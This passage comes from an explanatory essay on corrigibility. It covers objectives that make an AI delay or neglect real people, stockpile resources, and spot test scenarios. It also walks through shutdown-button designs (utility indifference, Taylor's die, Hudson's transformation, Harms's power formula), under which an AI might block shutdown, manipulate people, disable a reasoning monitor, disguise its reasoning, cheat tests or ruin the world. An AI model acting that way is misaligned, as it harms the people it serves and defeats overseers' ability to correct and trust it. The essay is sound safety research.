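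Without discounting, a longer wait always scores higher, as long as it ends. Waiting forever scores only 0.9, because it fails whenever the imposed goal is project 3. So no policy is best, because the AI can improve on any finite wait by adding more days. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes a similar problem. An agent can collect a reward once, and if it waits until step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k. An agent whose life has a last step should wait until then, but one that lives forever has a reason to postpone at every step.

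Discounting restores a best policy. Write h for the daily chance that the imposed goal arrives and w for the weight of the actual goal. After n days without a visible change, the AI should wait another day as long as

(1 − w) × h × γ × (1 − h)ⁿ > w × (1 − γ)

The left side is what the AI gains from the chance that a different goal arrives tomorrow. The right side is what it loses by delaying project 3 another day. The left side shrinks with each day that the owner's wishes stay the same, because it becomes more likely that the imposed goal has already arrived and is the same as her old one. With the numbers in the table, the AI stops waiting on day 218, when it puts the chance of this at 44 percent.

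The actual owner therefore gets her money after about seven months. Waiting forever would lower the score only from 0.453 to 0.448, or about 1 percent, so a slightly imprecise optimizer might never help her. With a million goals, the best wait is 1,374 days, or nearly four years, and ignoring her forever would lower the score by far too little to show in the table.

Steeper discounting shortens the wait. With ten goals, the AI funds project 3 immediately if a day's delay reduces the project's value by more than about 8 percent. With a million goals, the reduction must exceed 99.99 percent. Including the real case in the score works much better. If it makes up half the score, a discount of 1 percent a day is enough to make the AI fund project 3 today.

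The effect of discounting also depends on what the discount stands for. One interpretation, given in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), is that the agent will die with probability 1 − γ at each step. This is a reason to act soon, because an agent that waits may die first. In the model of Krakovna and colleagues, 1 − γ is instead the chance that a new task begins, which is a reason to hold back. In that case, a designer who increases 1 − γ to make an AI less patient could make it expect the new task sooner.

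The AI can also wait forever if the date of the imposed goal keeps moving. Suppose it recalculates J every morning, each time with the imposed goal arriving the next day. On Monday, funding project 3 scores 0.1, and waiting until Tuesday scores 1. On Tuesday, the AI does the same calculation with Wednesday in place of Tuesday. It always plans to help the next day, so it never helps. *Time Consistent Discounting* describes an agent that also delays forever. It plans to move right and then up, for a reward of 2/3, but after each move right it prefers to move right again, so it never collects anything. That agent's plans keep changing because of the way it discounts, whereas the AI at the vault keeps moving the date of the imposed goal. Ordinary discounting doesn't stop the AI from waiting unless a one-day delay removes more than 90 percent of the project's value. An AI that chooses one policy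 at the start and sticks to it avoids this version of the problem.

### Delaying, stockpiling and ignoring

"Waiting policy" can cover three kinds of behavior, which harm people in different ways. An AI that *delays* withholds its help for a while and then gives it. The harm depends on how long the delay lasts and what the person needs. A day's delay in funding a project is a nuisance, but 218 days without medicine could be fatal. The person's death would affect J only if it made goals harder to achieve in the hypothetical cases, as it usually would.

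An AI that *stockpiles* also builds up resources for the goal it expects, or stops people from using what they already have. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated restaurant with sushi on a conveyor belt. A person eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt, and no future task can then involve that dish. An agent rewarded for its ability to do future tasks took the sushi off the belt in every episode. Its current task didn't require the sushi, so it deprived a customer of a meal only to preserve its ability to do tasks that nobody had set.

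Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing the agent's behavior with a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent then earned no extra credit for keeping a future task possible if the default would have made it impossible. The interference disappeared in the exact version of the method and fell from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode in a version that used a neural network. They proved that the comparison removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic, and left the general case to future work.

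Stockpiling gets worse when resources grow. If the money in the vault grows by half a percent a day while each day of delay reduces its value by 1 percent, the AI with ten goals waits 287 days instead of 218. If the money grows by 2 percent a day, growth more than makes up for the delay, so the AI can always do better by waiting another day and would keep the vault shut even after the owner's goal had changed. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which an agent has a store of utility that doubles at every step but requires a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent that expects to go on forever maintains the store indefinitely and never uses it, which helps neither the real person nor the hypothetical ones.

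An AI that *ignores the present person* never helps her unless her goals change, even if it has plenty to spare. It need not save anything, and it could fund every new goal generously. This is the most serious of the three because it doesn't go away with time, and it can be hard to detect. For the first few months, she couldn't tell whether the AI would help her on day 218 or never.

### An AI that recognizes the hypothetical

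Ngo also objected that the hypothetical cases are strange. Anyone who knows a little about evolution can see that his world of paperclip lovers makes no sense. He thought there might be no answer to what the AI would be doing there, or that the AI might realize it was in a weird hypothetical world and behave accordingly.

The question might have no answer because "humans value paperclips" describes more than one possible world. In one, evolution took a different course, and its inhabitants might never have built this AI. In another, history was the same as ours until everyone's values suddenly changed. Pearl's do-operation produces something like the second world, because it changes the goal without changing its causes. People in that world would have human brains, childhoods and literature, but care only about paperclips.

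A capable AI would easily spot such a mismatch. Suppose it starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that it is in a hypothetical case, and that one in ten such cases makes the human care about paperclips above all else. Suppose also that only one real person in a billion does. If the AI then meets someone who does, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that she is hypothetical.

The AI needs only a policy that treats people with strange goals differently from people with ordinary ones. It doesn't need to form a belief about where it is. If nine of the ten goals in G are absurd, a policy that helps only people with absurd goals scores 0.9, the same as one that helps only after a visible change, but it doesn't require any change. If the designer sets the goal before the AI first observes the person, the AI can't wait for a change, but it can still favor strange goals.

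Current models can often tell staged scenarios from real ones. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the difference would choose the test about half the time. Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 1 percent. Using extra computation to make each step of the tests more lifelike raised these figures to 26 and 6 percent.

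Recognizing a test doesn't always affect what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) reports on the safety of models both in chat and in control of simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, the model seemed to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-turn episodes and in 6 percent of episodes where it acted repeatedly and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39 percent of the others, but overall the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the "correct" response might be to refuse, but it still carried out the hazardous instruction.

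This is only mildly reassuring for Ngo's proposal, because the models in these studies weren't trained to maximize J. An AI trained to maximize J would lose nothing by treating real people badly, provided it could reliably tell them from the hypothetical ones.

### Can we imagine the same person with another goal?

Ngo partly answered his own worry by saying that modeling someone as an agent already means being able to imagine her with another goal. If so, imposing a goal on her might be no more unnatural than any other intervention.

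This idea has some merit, since saying that a woman took her umbrella because she wanted to stay dry implies that she might have left it at home if she had wanted to get wet. Kenton and colleagues use a similar idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Their test changes the consequences of an agent's actions, while Ngo's changes its goal, but both identify an agent by what it would do in circumstances that haven't occurred.

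But imagining a person with another goal doesn't tell us what she would do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior and contains all of her skill, biases and mistakes. We need the planner to compute J, because J depends on how the owner would act with each goal in G. But we only see her act on the goals she really has.

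Suppose she always presses the button for project 3. Each of these planners fits what we see:

| Planner | What she wants, given that she presses 3 | J if the AI funds the project whose button she presses |
|---|---|---|
| She presses the button for the project she wants | Project 3 | 1 |
| She presses button 3 whatever she wants | It could be any project | 0.1 |
| She always presses the button after the one she wants | Project 2 | 0 |

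The same woman, vault and AI give a J of 1, 0.1 or 0, depending on which planner we assume. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any observed behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out silly planners. A planner that produces the same behavior whatever the person wants is about as simple as an explanation of her behavior can be, and a realistic account of human biases is more complicated. They conclude that we have to add assumptions about what counts as a reasonable planner, which observation alone can't supply.

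This doesn't refute Ngo's reply. People routinely make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. A designer can also give the AI a model of how people act on each goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes this approach, and its robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. But the quality of J then depends on the quality of that model, which the designer can't check against people's behavior under goals they have never had.

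Ngo's reply also leaves most of the recognition problem unsolved, because it addresses how we imagine the person, not how the AI responds to her. Every intervention creates a mismatch between a variable's new value and its past. In the gas grill example, the mismatch between flame and knob is harmless because the meat cooks the same way wherever the knob is set. But an AI that maximizes J may score higher by looking for the mismatch.

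The reply works best for goals that someone with the person's history might well have had. In the town of doctors and musicians, many musicians' children want to study medicine, so an AI that meets one learns very little about whether she is hypothetical. A designer could fill G with goals of this kind and leave out the paperclip goal. The AI would then find it harder to tell the imagined people from the real ones, but G would give no weight to the unusual goals that some real people have.

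## The same fault in designs for a shutdown button

An AI that maximizes J goes wrong because its score depends on a change of goals that may never happen. Planning for a rare intervention had already caused problems in designs for a shutdown button. These problems are easier to follow than those with human goals, because a button has only two positions.

### Paying the AI not to care

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would leave the detonator alone, because a plan that includes seizing it is more complicated and more likely to fail.

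The designer produces this indifference by compensating the AI for whatever it loses by being shut down. The sorting machine from the earlier example sorts 1,000 parcels if left running and none if shut down. Suppose its programmers have an even chance of pressing the button, and blocking the button means sorting 50 fewer parcels. If the designer offers a fixed reward for shutting down, any reward worth less than 900 parcels makes blocking worthwhile. A reward worth 1,200 gives the machine a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by crushing parcels on purpose. A reward worth 1,000 removes both incentives, but if a faster conveyor later lets the machine sort 1,500 parcels, it again has a reason to block the button.

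The compensation therefore has to change with what the AI expects. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the AI's utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody presses it

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Here U_N is the normal goal, U_S rewards shutting down, and f depends on what the AI did before the press. The term f subtracts the utility the AI expects from being shut down and adds the utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button. They proved that such an AI shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

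The term f also compensates the AI for damage that the AI itself causes. Suppose the AI writes software for a fleet of forklifts, and making them obey the shutdown button would mean handling one fewer parcel. If it leaves this feature out, a shutdown would score minus a million under U_S, because the forklifts would keep driving. But f would rise by a million to offset this. The AI expects 1,000 without the feature and 999 with it, so it leaves the feature out.

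The other failure comes from the words "given no press" in the formula. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays up only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the AI builds the arm. It acts as though a commitment to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. An AI that couldn't reach the button could commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and left the question to future work.

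Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on these attempts, describes the same trick in a design that gives the pressed and unpressed cases fixed weights, such as 25 and 75 percent respectively. If an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit Earth, the AI commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits and not otherwise. Because the pressed case always has a weight of 25 percent in its score, the AI behaves as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25 percent.

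Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed setting the button's position with Pearl's do-operation instead, which cuts the causal arrows from the rest of the world to the button. If we set the button to "up" this way, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm is useless.

### A die and two hidden mechanisms

Taylor showed how to imitate this intervention with a physical device. The design uses two utility functions, U_a for normal operation and U_b for after a press, and the button can go down only at time t. A three-sided die, X, determines how the button works.

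| Die | Chance | What the button does | What the AI's score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε (very small) | A hidden mechanism holds it up, even if someone pushes | q × U_a |
| b | ε | A hidden mechanism presses it down, even if nobody pushes | (1 − q) × U_b |
| ∅ | 1 − 2ε | It works normally | Nothing |

The AI can see whether the button goes down but can't see the die. Its utility function is

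U = q[X=a]U_a + (1−q)[X=b]U_b

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The AI's expected score is the same as if the designer had used interventions directly:

ε × (q × E[U_a | do(button up)] + (1 − q) × E[U_b | do(button down)])

If the button goes down, the AI pursues U_b, because b is the only case with any weight in which this can happen. If the button stays up, only case a matters, so the AI pursues U_a. The die has almost always landed on ∅, which means the button is working normally, but the AI's policy can't distinguish that case from the others. People can therefore shut the AI down by pushing the button.

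The AI also has no reason to touch the button or guard it, because it can affect whether the button goes down only in case ∅, which adds nothing to the score. In case a, the button stays up even if someone pushes it, and in case b, it goes down even if the AI has welded a cover over it.

Before time t, the AI pursues a weighted mixture of U_a and U_b. Taylor noted that it will also gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed. This already resembles the behavior of an AI that waits for a person's goals to change.

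### Paying 500 times too much, and other bad bets

One of the two problems Taylor found with the design is that the AI accepts bad bets. This happens because, in the cases it optimizes for, the button's position doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it, while in reality the two nearly always match.

Taylor gave no numbers, so these are not hers. Let q = 1/2, let each mechanism operate with probability 0.001, and suppose that people push the button 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that money is equally useful under U_a and U_b. Someone offers the AI a ticket that pays 1 if the button goes down with nobody pushing. This never happens in case a, and it happens 99 percent of the time in case b. The AI values the ticket at

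0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

In reality, the ticket pays only if the die lands on b and nobody pushes, so it is worth 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001. If the AI buys a thousand of these tickets at 0.40 each, it expects a profit of 95, but on average it will lose 399, and it will almost always lose the full 400. If the mechanism were rarer, with ε at one in a million, the AI would still pay up to 0.495 for a ticket worth about a millionth.

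The assumption about money matters because an AI that is about to shut down may have no use for money. If so, the AI won't buy the ticket, but it will sell promises to pay if the button goes down, since it never has to pay in case a and doesn't mind paying in case b. It would promise a million in exchange for a penny, even though the button actually goes down about 1.1 percent of the time, so the promise costs its owners about 11,000 on average.

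### Stopping people from using other means

The other problem is what people do if the button fails. Taylor supposed that they would try to shut the AI down some other way, such as with bombs, and credited the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

In case a, which provides half the score in the numbers above, the button always fails. One time in a hundred, someone pushes it, sees that it hasn't moved and uses the bombs. If U_a counts parcels and the bombs would reduce the day's output from 1,000 to zero, the AI expects to lose 10 parcels to bombing. It will therefore give up to 10 parcels of output to prevent the bombing, for example by manipulating people into trusting it. In reality, someone pushes a button that the mechanism is holding up only once in 100,000 times, so preventing the bombing would be worth a hundredth of a parcel.

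If the AI manipulated people only after the button failed, it would rarely manipulate anyone. But preparing in advance may be easier, and the AI would then manipulate people or dispose of the bombs in every case, including the 99.8 percent in which the button works. Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs when the button fails, but thought this was brittle and unrealistic.

Taylor traced both problems to the AI ignoring almost all of the real probability, which leaves it with strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend and do. She thought a design that avoids causal interventions, including ones imitated by a rare event, would be better, but was unsure whether one existed. Arbital records a similar suspicion that an AI reasoning with the do-operation might misbehave because it gives the actual world zero or near-zero probability.

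### What the button has in common with waiting

In both designs, the score comes from cases where something outside the normal course of events sets a variable, and the case that actually occurs has little or no weight. The variable is the button's position in Taylor's design and the person's goal in Ngo's. Both AIs save resources and delay decisions until they see how the variable has been set.

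The designs have different consequences for real people. A real button is always either up or down, and each position matches a case in the objective of Taylor's AI. Whatever people do with the button, the AI pursues the right utility function afterwards. Its mistakes come from the link between the button and people's intentions. An AI that maximizes J, however, may have an owner whose goals never visibly change. Her situation matches only the hypothetical case that imposes the goal she already has, and G may not include it. That AI can neglect her even if its beliefs about her are perfectly accurate. Taylor's AI also knows that its wait ends at time t, whereas Ngo's may not know when the change will come.

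The obvious repair also works less well in Taylor's design than under J. Giving the real case half the weight made neglecting the owner a poor policy under J. Giving case ∅ half the weight in Taylor's design would bring back the original shutdown problem, because the AI could then gain by interfering with a working button. With 1,000 parcels at stake, a shutdown worth zero and a 1 percent chance that the button is pushed, the AI would block the button if doing so meant losing six parcels or fewer.

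A more recent design may have a related weakness. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to compare only histories of the same length, so that they wouldn't sacrifice anything to lengthen their own history by avoiding shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

### Rewarding the AI as if it had refused

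*Corrigibility Transformation*, which Rubi Hudson released in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also relies on a hypothetical case. It predicts how well each action would serve the AI's original goal if the AI refused all updates, meaning any changes to its goal, including a shutdown. The AI then receives that predicted reward even if it accepts the updates.

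Hudson's example is an agent moving across a grid to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. With an ordinary goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses any request to shut down. If its designers forbid refusals, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it tries to trigger them.

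The transformation has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel. Each action a then comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses updates, and a₁, which accepts them. The agent no longer gains anything by paying to prevent a request.
2. For each action, predict the total future reward under the original goal if the agent takes version a₀ and keeps pursuing that goal. Call this prediction Q(s, a₀), where s is the current state.
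3. Pay the agent Q(s, a₀) whichever version it chooses, plus a bonus δ if it chooses a₁.
4. Make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about its reward for the present action. It receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

The new reward is therefore

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × [i = 1]

The values below are invented, but they put the actions in the same order as Hudson does. The tile triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time, and δ is 1.

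| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refusing shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refusing shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accepting shutdown | 8 | 9 |
| Go directly, accepting shutdown | 1 | 11 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown on the way. It is myopic but can act on long plans, because the prediction Q already covers the distant future.

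The main theorem covers every goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. The transformed version of such a goal is corrigible, meaning that the same actions would always be best even if the agent's goal were guaranteed not to be updated through designated channels. If the world also responds the same way to agents that act alike, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as the untransformed agent does until the first update request. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal when that goal is sure to persist, and that the agent has no reason to avoid being overridden mid-action.

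Another theorem explains why the reward comes before the action. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can be indifferent to mid-action overrides only if its reward depends on the present state and its choice, not on what happens next. Giving the reward early also removes the incentive to tamper with it, because any tampering would happen after the reward had been given.

An extended version deals with the forklift problem by penalizing actions that create incorrigible agents. It makes the large assumption that designers already have a list of those actions. For the short term, Hudson suggests approximating the list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

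### Three experiments

Hudson trained agents on a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Each tile shut the agent down with probability 0.9 unless the agent pressed a button to disable that tile. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown 89 percent of the time when both tiles were active and 92 percent when only the designated one was. These rates are close to the maximum possible, given how often the tile sent a signal. Agents with ordinary training accepted 6 to 8 percent of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse disabled the designated tile in 63 and 80 percent of runs.

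The comparison with agents that earned a large reward for shutting down is less informative. Those agents accepted shutdown only 9 percent of the time, even though accepting earned a reward of 128 and reaching the target earned 32. They evidently hadn't learned which choice earned more, perhaps because all the agents had first practiced on actions that refused shutdown. The transformed agents earned their bonus for every action that accepted updates, so they had far more chances to learn.

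In another grid, agents collected fruit, and some unripe fruit triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. The transformed agents accepted the update 95 to 98 percent of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted it about 5 percent of the time. A large reward for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell from 96 percent to 74 percent when fruit was scarce.

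The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The models were prompted to cheat and warned that their code wouldn't run if a monitor reading their reasoning detected that they intended to cheat.

| Average over the three models | Ordinary goal, no way to disable the monitor | Ordinary goal, able to disable it | Transformed goal, able to disable it |
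|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated successfully | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

These figures are weak evidence that the transformation works. The ordinary prompt told models to pass the tests "without getting caught by the monitor". The transformed prompt dropped that phrase and told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. Models that obeyed this instruction would leave the monitor on whether or not the theory was right. Hudson expects training to instill the transformed goal more robustly than a prompt does, but hasn't tested this on language models.

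Language models also may not pursue goals in the way the theorems assume. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a forum post on the same idea, argues that the transformed rewards reinforce corrigible behavior whether or not a model is goal-directed.

### Does refusing avoid Taylor's problems?

Hudson's hypothetical case is much closer to reality than Taylor's. Refusing updates and accepting them lead to the same outcomes unless someone sends one. If people send an update 1 percent of the time, the prediction describes what really happens in the other 99 percent of cases, while Taylor's AI cares about only 0.2 percent. Hudson's AI also keeps accurate beliefs about the button, because refusing an update changes what happens after a push but not who pushes. If the button goes down by itself once in a thousand times, the AI correctly values the ticket from Taylor's bad bet at about 0.001.

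The sorting machine can still make other bad bets. Suppose someone offers it one parcel in return for a promise to give up 1,000 parcels if an update ever takes effect. The machine predicts a future in which it refuses every update, so it expects to give up nothing and takes the offer. But it actually accepts updates, so if the chance of one is 1 percent, it gives up 10 parcels on average. It will similarly prepare for a future in which it keeps its present goal, even if people are about to replace that goal. Soares and colleagues found that an indifferent AI also acts as if nobody will press the shutdown button.

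The machine would also still have a reason to prevent people from resisting it. If it refused to shut down, people might pull the plug. The prediction includes that possibility, so with the earlier numbers the machine would give up as many as 10 parcels to put the plug out of reach before anyone asked it to shut down. It would then accept a shutdown request through the designated channel, but people would have lost their backup if that channel failed.

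Hudson's theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only designated channels. In the first experiment, the intended behavior even included disabling the undesignated tile. Designers could designate the plug too, but the machine would then need a way to refuse a power cut without penalty, such as a battery. Hudson acknowledges that an AI could prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests combining the transformation with incentives to act conservatively.

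The transformation also wouldn't stop an AI from waiting for people's goals to change. The transformed AI acts as it would under the original goal, except that it doesn't resist updates. If a designer could write J as a reward function of the kind the theorems cover, the transformed AI would still keep the vault shut for as long as that scored best under J. But its owner could replace J through a designated channel once she noticed.

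## A power formula that subtracts a baseline

Utility indifference, Taylor's die and Hudson's transformation all start with an ordinary goal, such as sorting parcels, and are meant to stop it from interfering with correction. In 2024, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed leaving the ordinary goal out. The AI's only goal would be corrigibility, and it would do useful work because people told it to. Harms calls this Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST) and wrote a formula for human power to go with it. In 2025, he announced that the formula rewards an AI for ruining the world.

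### An AI with no other goal

Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal, the person or group in charge of it, to fix its flaws and mistakes. Such an agent still has a reason to do the tasks it is given. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose principal tells it to draw cats. The number of cat pictures doesn't affect her power to correct the agent, but refusing even one order would reduce that power, so the agent draws the cats.

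In another example, an agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the human wants it that way. The agent closes the door and tells her. If she wanted it open, she can still let the food get warm later, but if the agent had left it open and she wanted it closed, nobody could make the food fresh again.

Harms argues that adding any goal besides corrigibility is dangerous because it gives the AI a reason to resist correction. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he imagined an AI that is 99 percent corrigible and cares 1 percent about paperclips. Escaping from the lab would greatly advance the paperclip goal but seriously violate corrigibility, and Harms said we wouldn't know which would win. He thinks earlier researchers failed because they built a willingness to shut down separately and then tried to attach it to some other goal, which he compares to growing an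 animal's organs one by one and stitching them together.

He would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI for now, but he claims that corrigibility is the least dangerous goal for companies to give it if they are going to build it anyway. He doesn't claim that CAST is safe, and he warns that a corrigible AI in the wrong hands is extremely open to misuse.

### Two sets of values

Harms's power formula compares how well a person does when she acts on her own values with how well she would have done by acting on someone else's. The calculation has four steps:

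1. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, independently from Q, a fixed distribution that plays the same role as Ngo's G.
2. Draw an action a that the person might take if her values were v.
3. Draw an outcome d that might follow if she took action a while her values were v′, and score it by v.
4. Draw an action a′ that she might take if her values were v′, and an outcome d′ that might follow. Score this outcome by v as well.

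Her power is the average score from step 3 minus the average score from step 4:

power(x) = average of v(d) − average of v(d′)

Here x is her situation, including the AI and its policy. In symbols, a comes from P(a | x, v) and d from P(d | x, v′, a), while a′ comes from P(a | x, v′) and d′ from P(d | x, v′, a′). The subtracted average is the baseline term, which Harms included so that zero would mean having no power.

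In step 3, strangely, the person has one set of values and acts on another. Harms added this mismatch to fix a problem in an earlier version, which compared her action with doing nothing. Suppose her body language reveals what she wants, and an AI rearranges the universe to suit her as soon as she does anything. She would count as powerful under the earlier version, even though which action she chose made no difference. The mismatch tests whether the world responds to her action or to signs of her wishes.

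Harms illustrates the formula with Queen Alice, whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, she rates broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favorite 90 percent of the time and each of the other dishes 5 percent of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered only 70 percent of the time and each of the other dishes 15 percent. Alice therefore gets pizza 64.5 percent of the time and cake and broccoli 17.75 percent each, for an average rating of 44.5.

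For the baseline, she orders as someone with random values would. Each dish is equally likely to arrive, so the average value to her is (80 + 10 − 50) / 3, or about 13.3. Here v is fixed as Alice's actual values and only v′ is random, but the full formula averages over v too.

| Alice's servants | What her meals are worth to her | First term | Baseline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often bring the wrong dish | 44.5 | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
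| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her body language and ignore her orders | 80 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

Harms gives the first two results as about 31 and about 56, so better servants make Alice more powerful, as expected. But servants who always know what she wants and bring it regardless of what she orders leave her with no power, even though she eats pizza every night. In step 3, they respond to the random values v′ instead of her order, so a random dish arrives, just as in the baseline.

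This zero is meant to capture the difference between being satisfied and being in control. Servants who ignore Alice's orders would also ignore an order to stop, so if they misread her one day, she could not correct them. An AI that has become certain of what people want is in the same position as these servants, and it gets no credit under Harms's formula for being right. It does get credit under Ngo's J, which measures how well the outcome meets an imposed goal. By that measure, the servants who read Alice's body language are the best of the three, because they never make the mistakes she makes when ordering.

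A reader asked Harms why an AI maximizing his formula wouldn't get people to ask for whatever is easiest to provide. He replied with the example of an AI that makes Alice order pizza whatever her values are. Her order is then the same in both terms of the formula, so the terms cancel and her power is zero.

### Why Q is fixed, and what happens at the off switch

Harms first considered setting Q to the real probabilities of different values, but an AI could then raise the score by changing those probabilities. Suppose there are ten possible value systems, a perfectly served world is worth 1 to the system it serves and 0 to the others, and the AI follows orders. The first term is 1, and the baseline is the chance that two random draws give the same system. If one system has a probability of 90 percent and the other nine share the rest, the baseline is about 0.81 and power is about 0.19. If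 the AI scrambles people's values until all ten are equally likely, the baseline falls to 0.1 and power rises to 0.9. Harms instead fixed Q in advance, which removes this particular incentive but means that Q doesn't describe what people are likely to want. He chose weights that favor simple value systems, because there are infinitely many possible systems and they can't all have equal weight. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary.

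He also applied the formula to the shutdown button, where the AI moves both before and after the principal. Even if the AI is almost certain that the principal wants it to shut down, it doesn't shut down on its first move, because it would then be unable to respond if she asked for something else. Instead, it helps her express what she wants. When she presses the button, it shuts down, because someone who wanted it to shut down would press it.

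This result was encouraging because the AI obeys the button even if it knows everything about her. But the example leaves out the useful work the AI should be doing before anyone presses the button. Harms's full corrigibility score also multiplied a power term by a factor that penalizes changes to the principal's values. That factor doesn't prevent the problem he found later, because an AI can ruin the world without changing what anyone wants.

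### Obeying only when orders and wishes disagree

Harms had already noticed in 2024 that an AI can raise the score by lowering the baseline, because the formula subtracts it. For example, the AI could give people what they ask for in a form that everyone with different values would hate. Harms wrote that he wasn't sure how worried to be and that the matter needed more thought.

He concluded that the AI would be obedient and deferential, even with perfect knowledge. His reasoning was that in the first term, the AI sees an action based on v, so it knows what to optimize for. In the baseline, it sees only v′, so it can't deliberately harm v. And if it stopped following people's actions, it would risk lowering the first term.

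He had overlooked that the AI could compare what a person wants with what she does. The two usually disagree in the first term, because they come from separate draws, but always agree in the baseline, because both come from v′. An AI can therefore obey people whose actions don't match their values and ruin the world for people whose actions do. The first group provides most of the first term, while the second provides the whole baseline, which the AI is trying to minimize.

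Alice's servants could do this with poison. As an addition to Harms's example, suppose every value system rates a poisoned meal at −100. The servants check whether Alice has ordered the dish that she appears to want. If she has, they poison it, and otherwise they bring what she ordered. In the first term, a random set of apparent wishes matches her order a third of the time, so the average is (1/3) × (−100) + (2/3) × 70, or 13.3. In the baseline, people order their own favorite 90 percent of the time and get poison, for an average of −88.7. Alice's power is therefore 102, nearly twice what it is with honest and reliable servants, even though these servants poison her nine nights out of ten and otherwise bring her a meal that she ordered by mistake.

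Possible repairs are easier to test on a simpler case. The numbers are again invented, since Harms made the argument in algebra. Q contains ten equally likely value systems, and people's actions always reveal their values. The AI can produce any outcome. A world optimized for one system is worth 1 to that system and 0 to the other nine, and a ruined world is worth −1 to all ten.

| Policy of the AI | First term | Baseline | Power |
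|---|---|---|---|
| Do what people's actions ask for | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ruin the world if actions match values, otherwise obey | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 |

The ruin policy scores twice as much as the obedient policy, and no policy can do better. When v and v′ are the same, the first term and the baseline describe the same person doing the same thing, so they cancel no matter what the AI does to her. When v and v′ differ, the ruin policy gets the best possible result in the first term and the worst possible in the baseline.

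Real people act on their own values, apart from occasional mistakes, and that is the case that cancels out of the formula. An AI following the ruin policy would therefore ruin the world for all of them. Under J, an AI could neglect a person because her actual goal had little weight, but under this formula it has a reason to harm her. Harms suggested that the AI would probably begin by making itself incorrigible and then turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage. He thought it might also torture people, since it would look for whatever ranks lowest under the value systems in Q.

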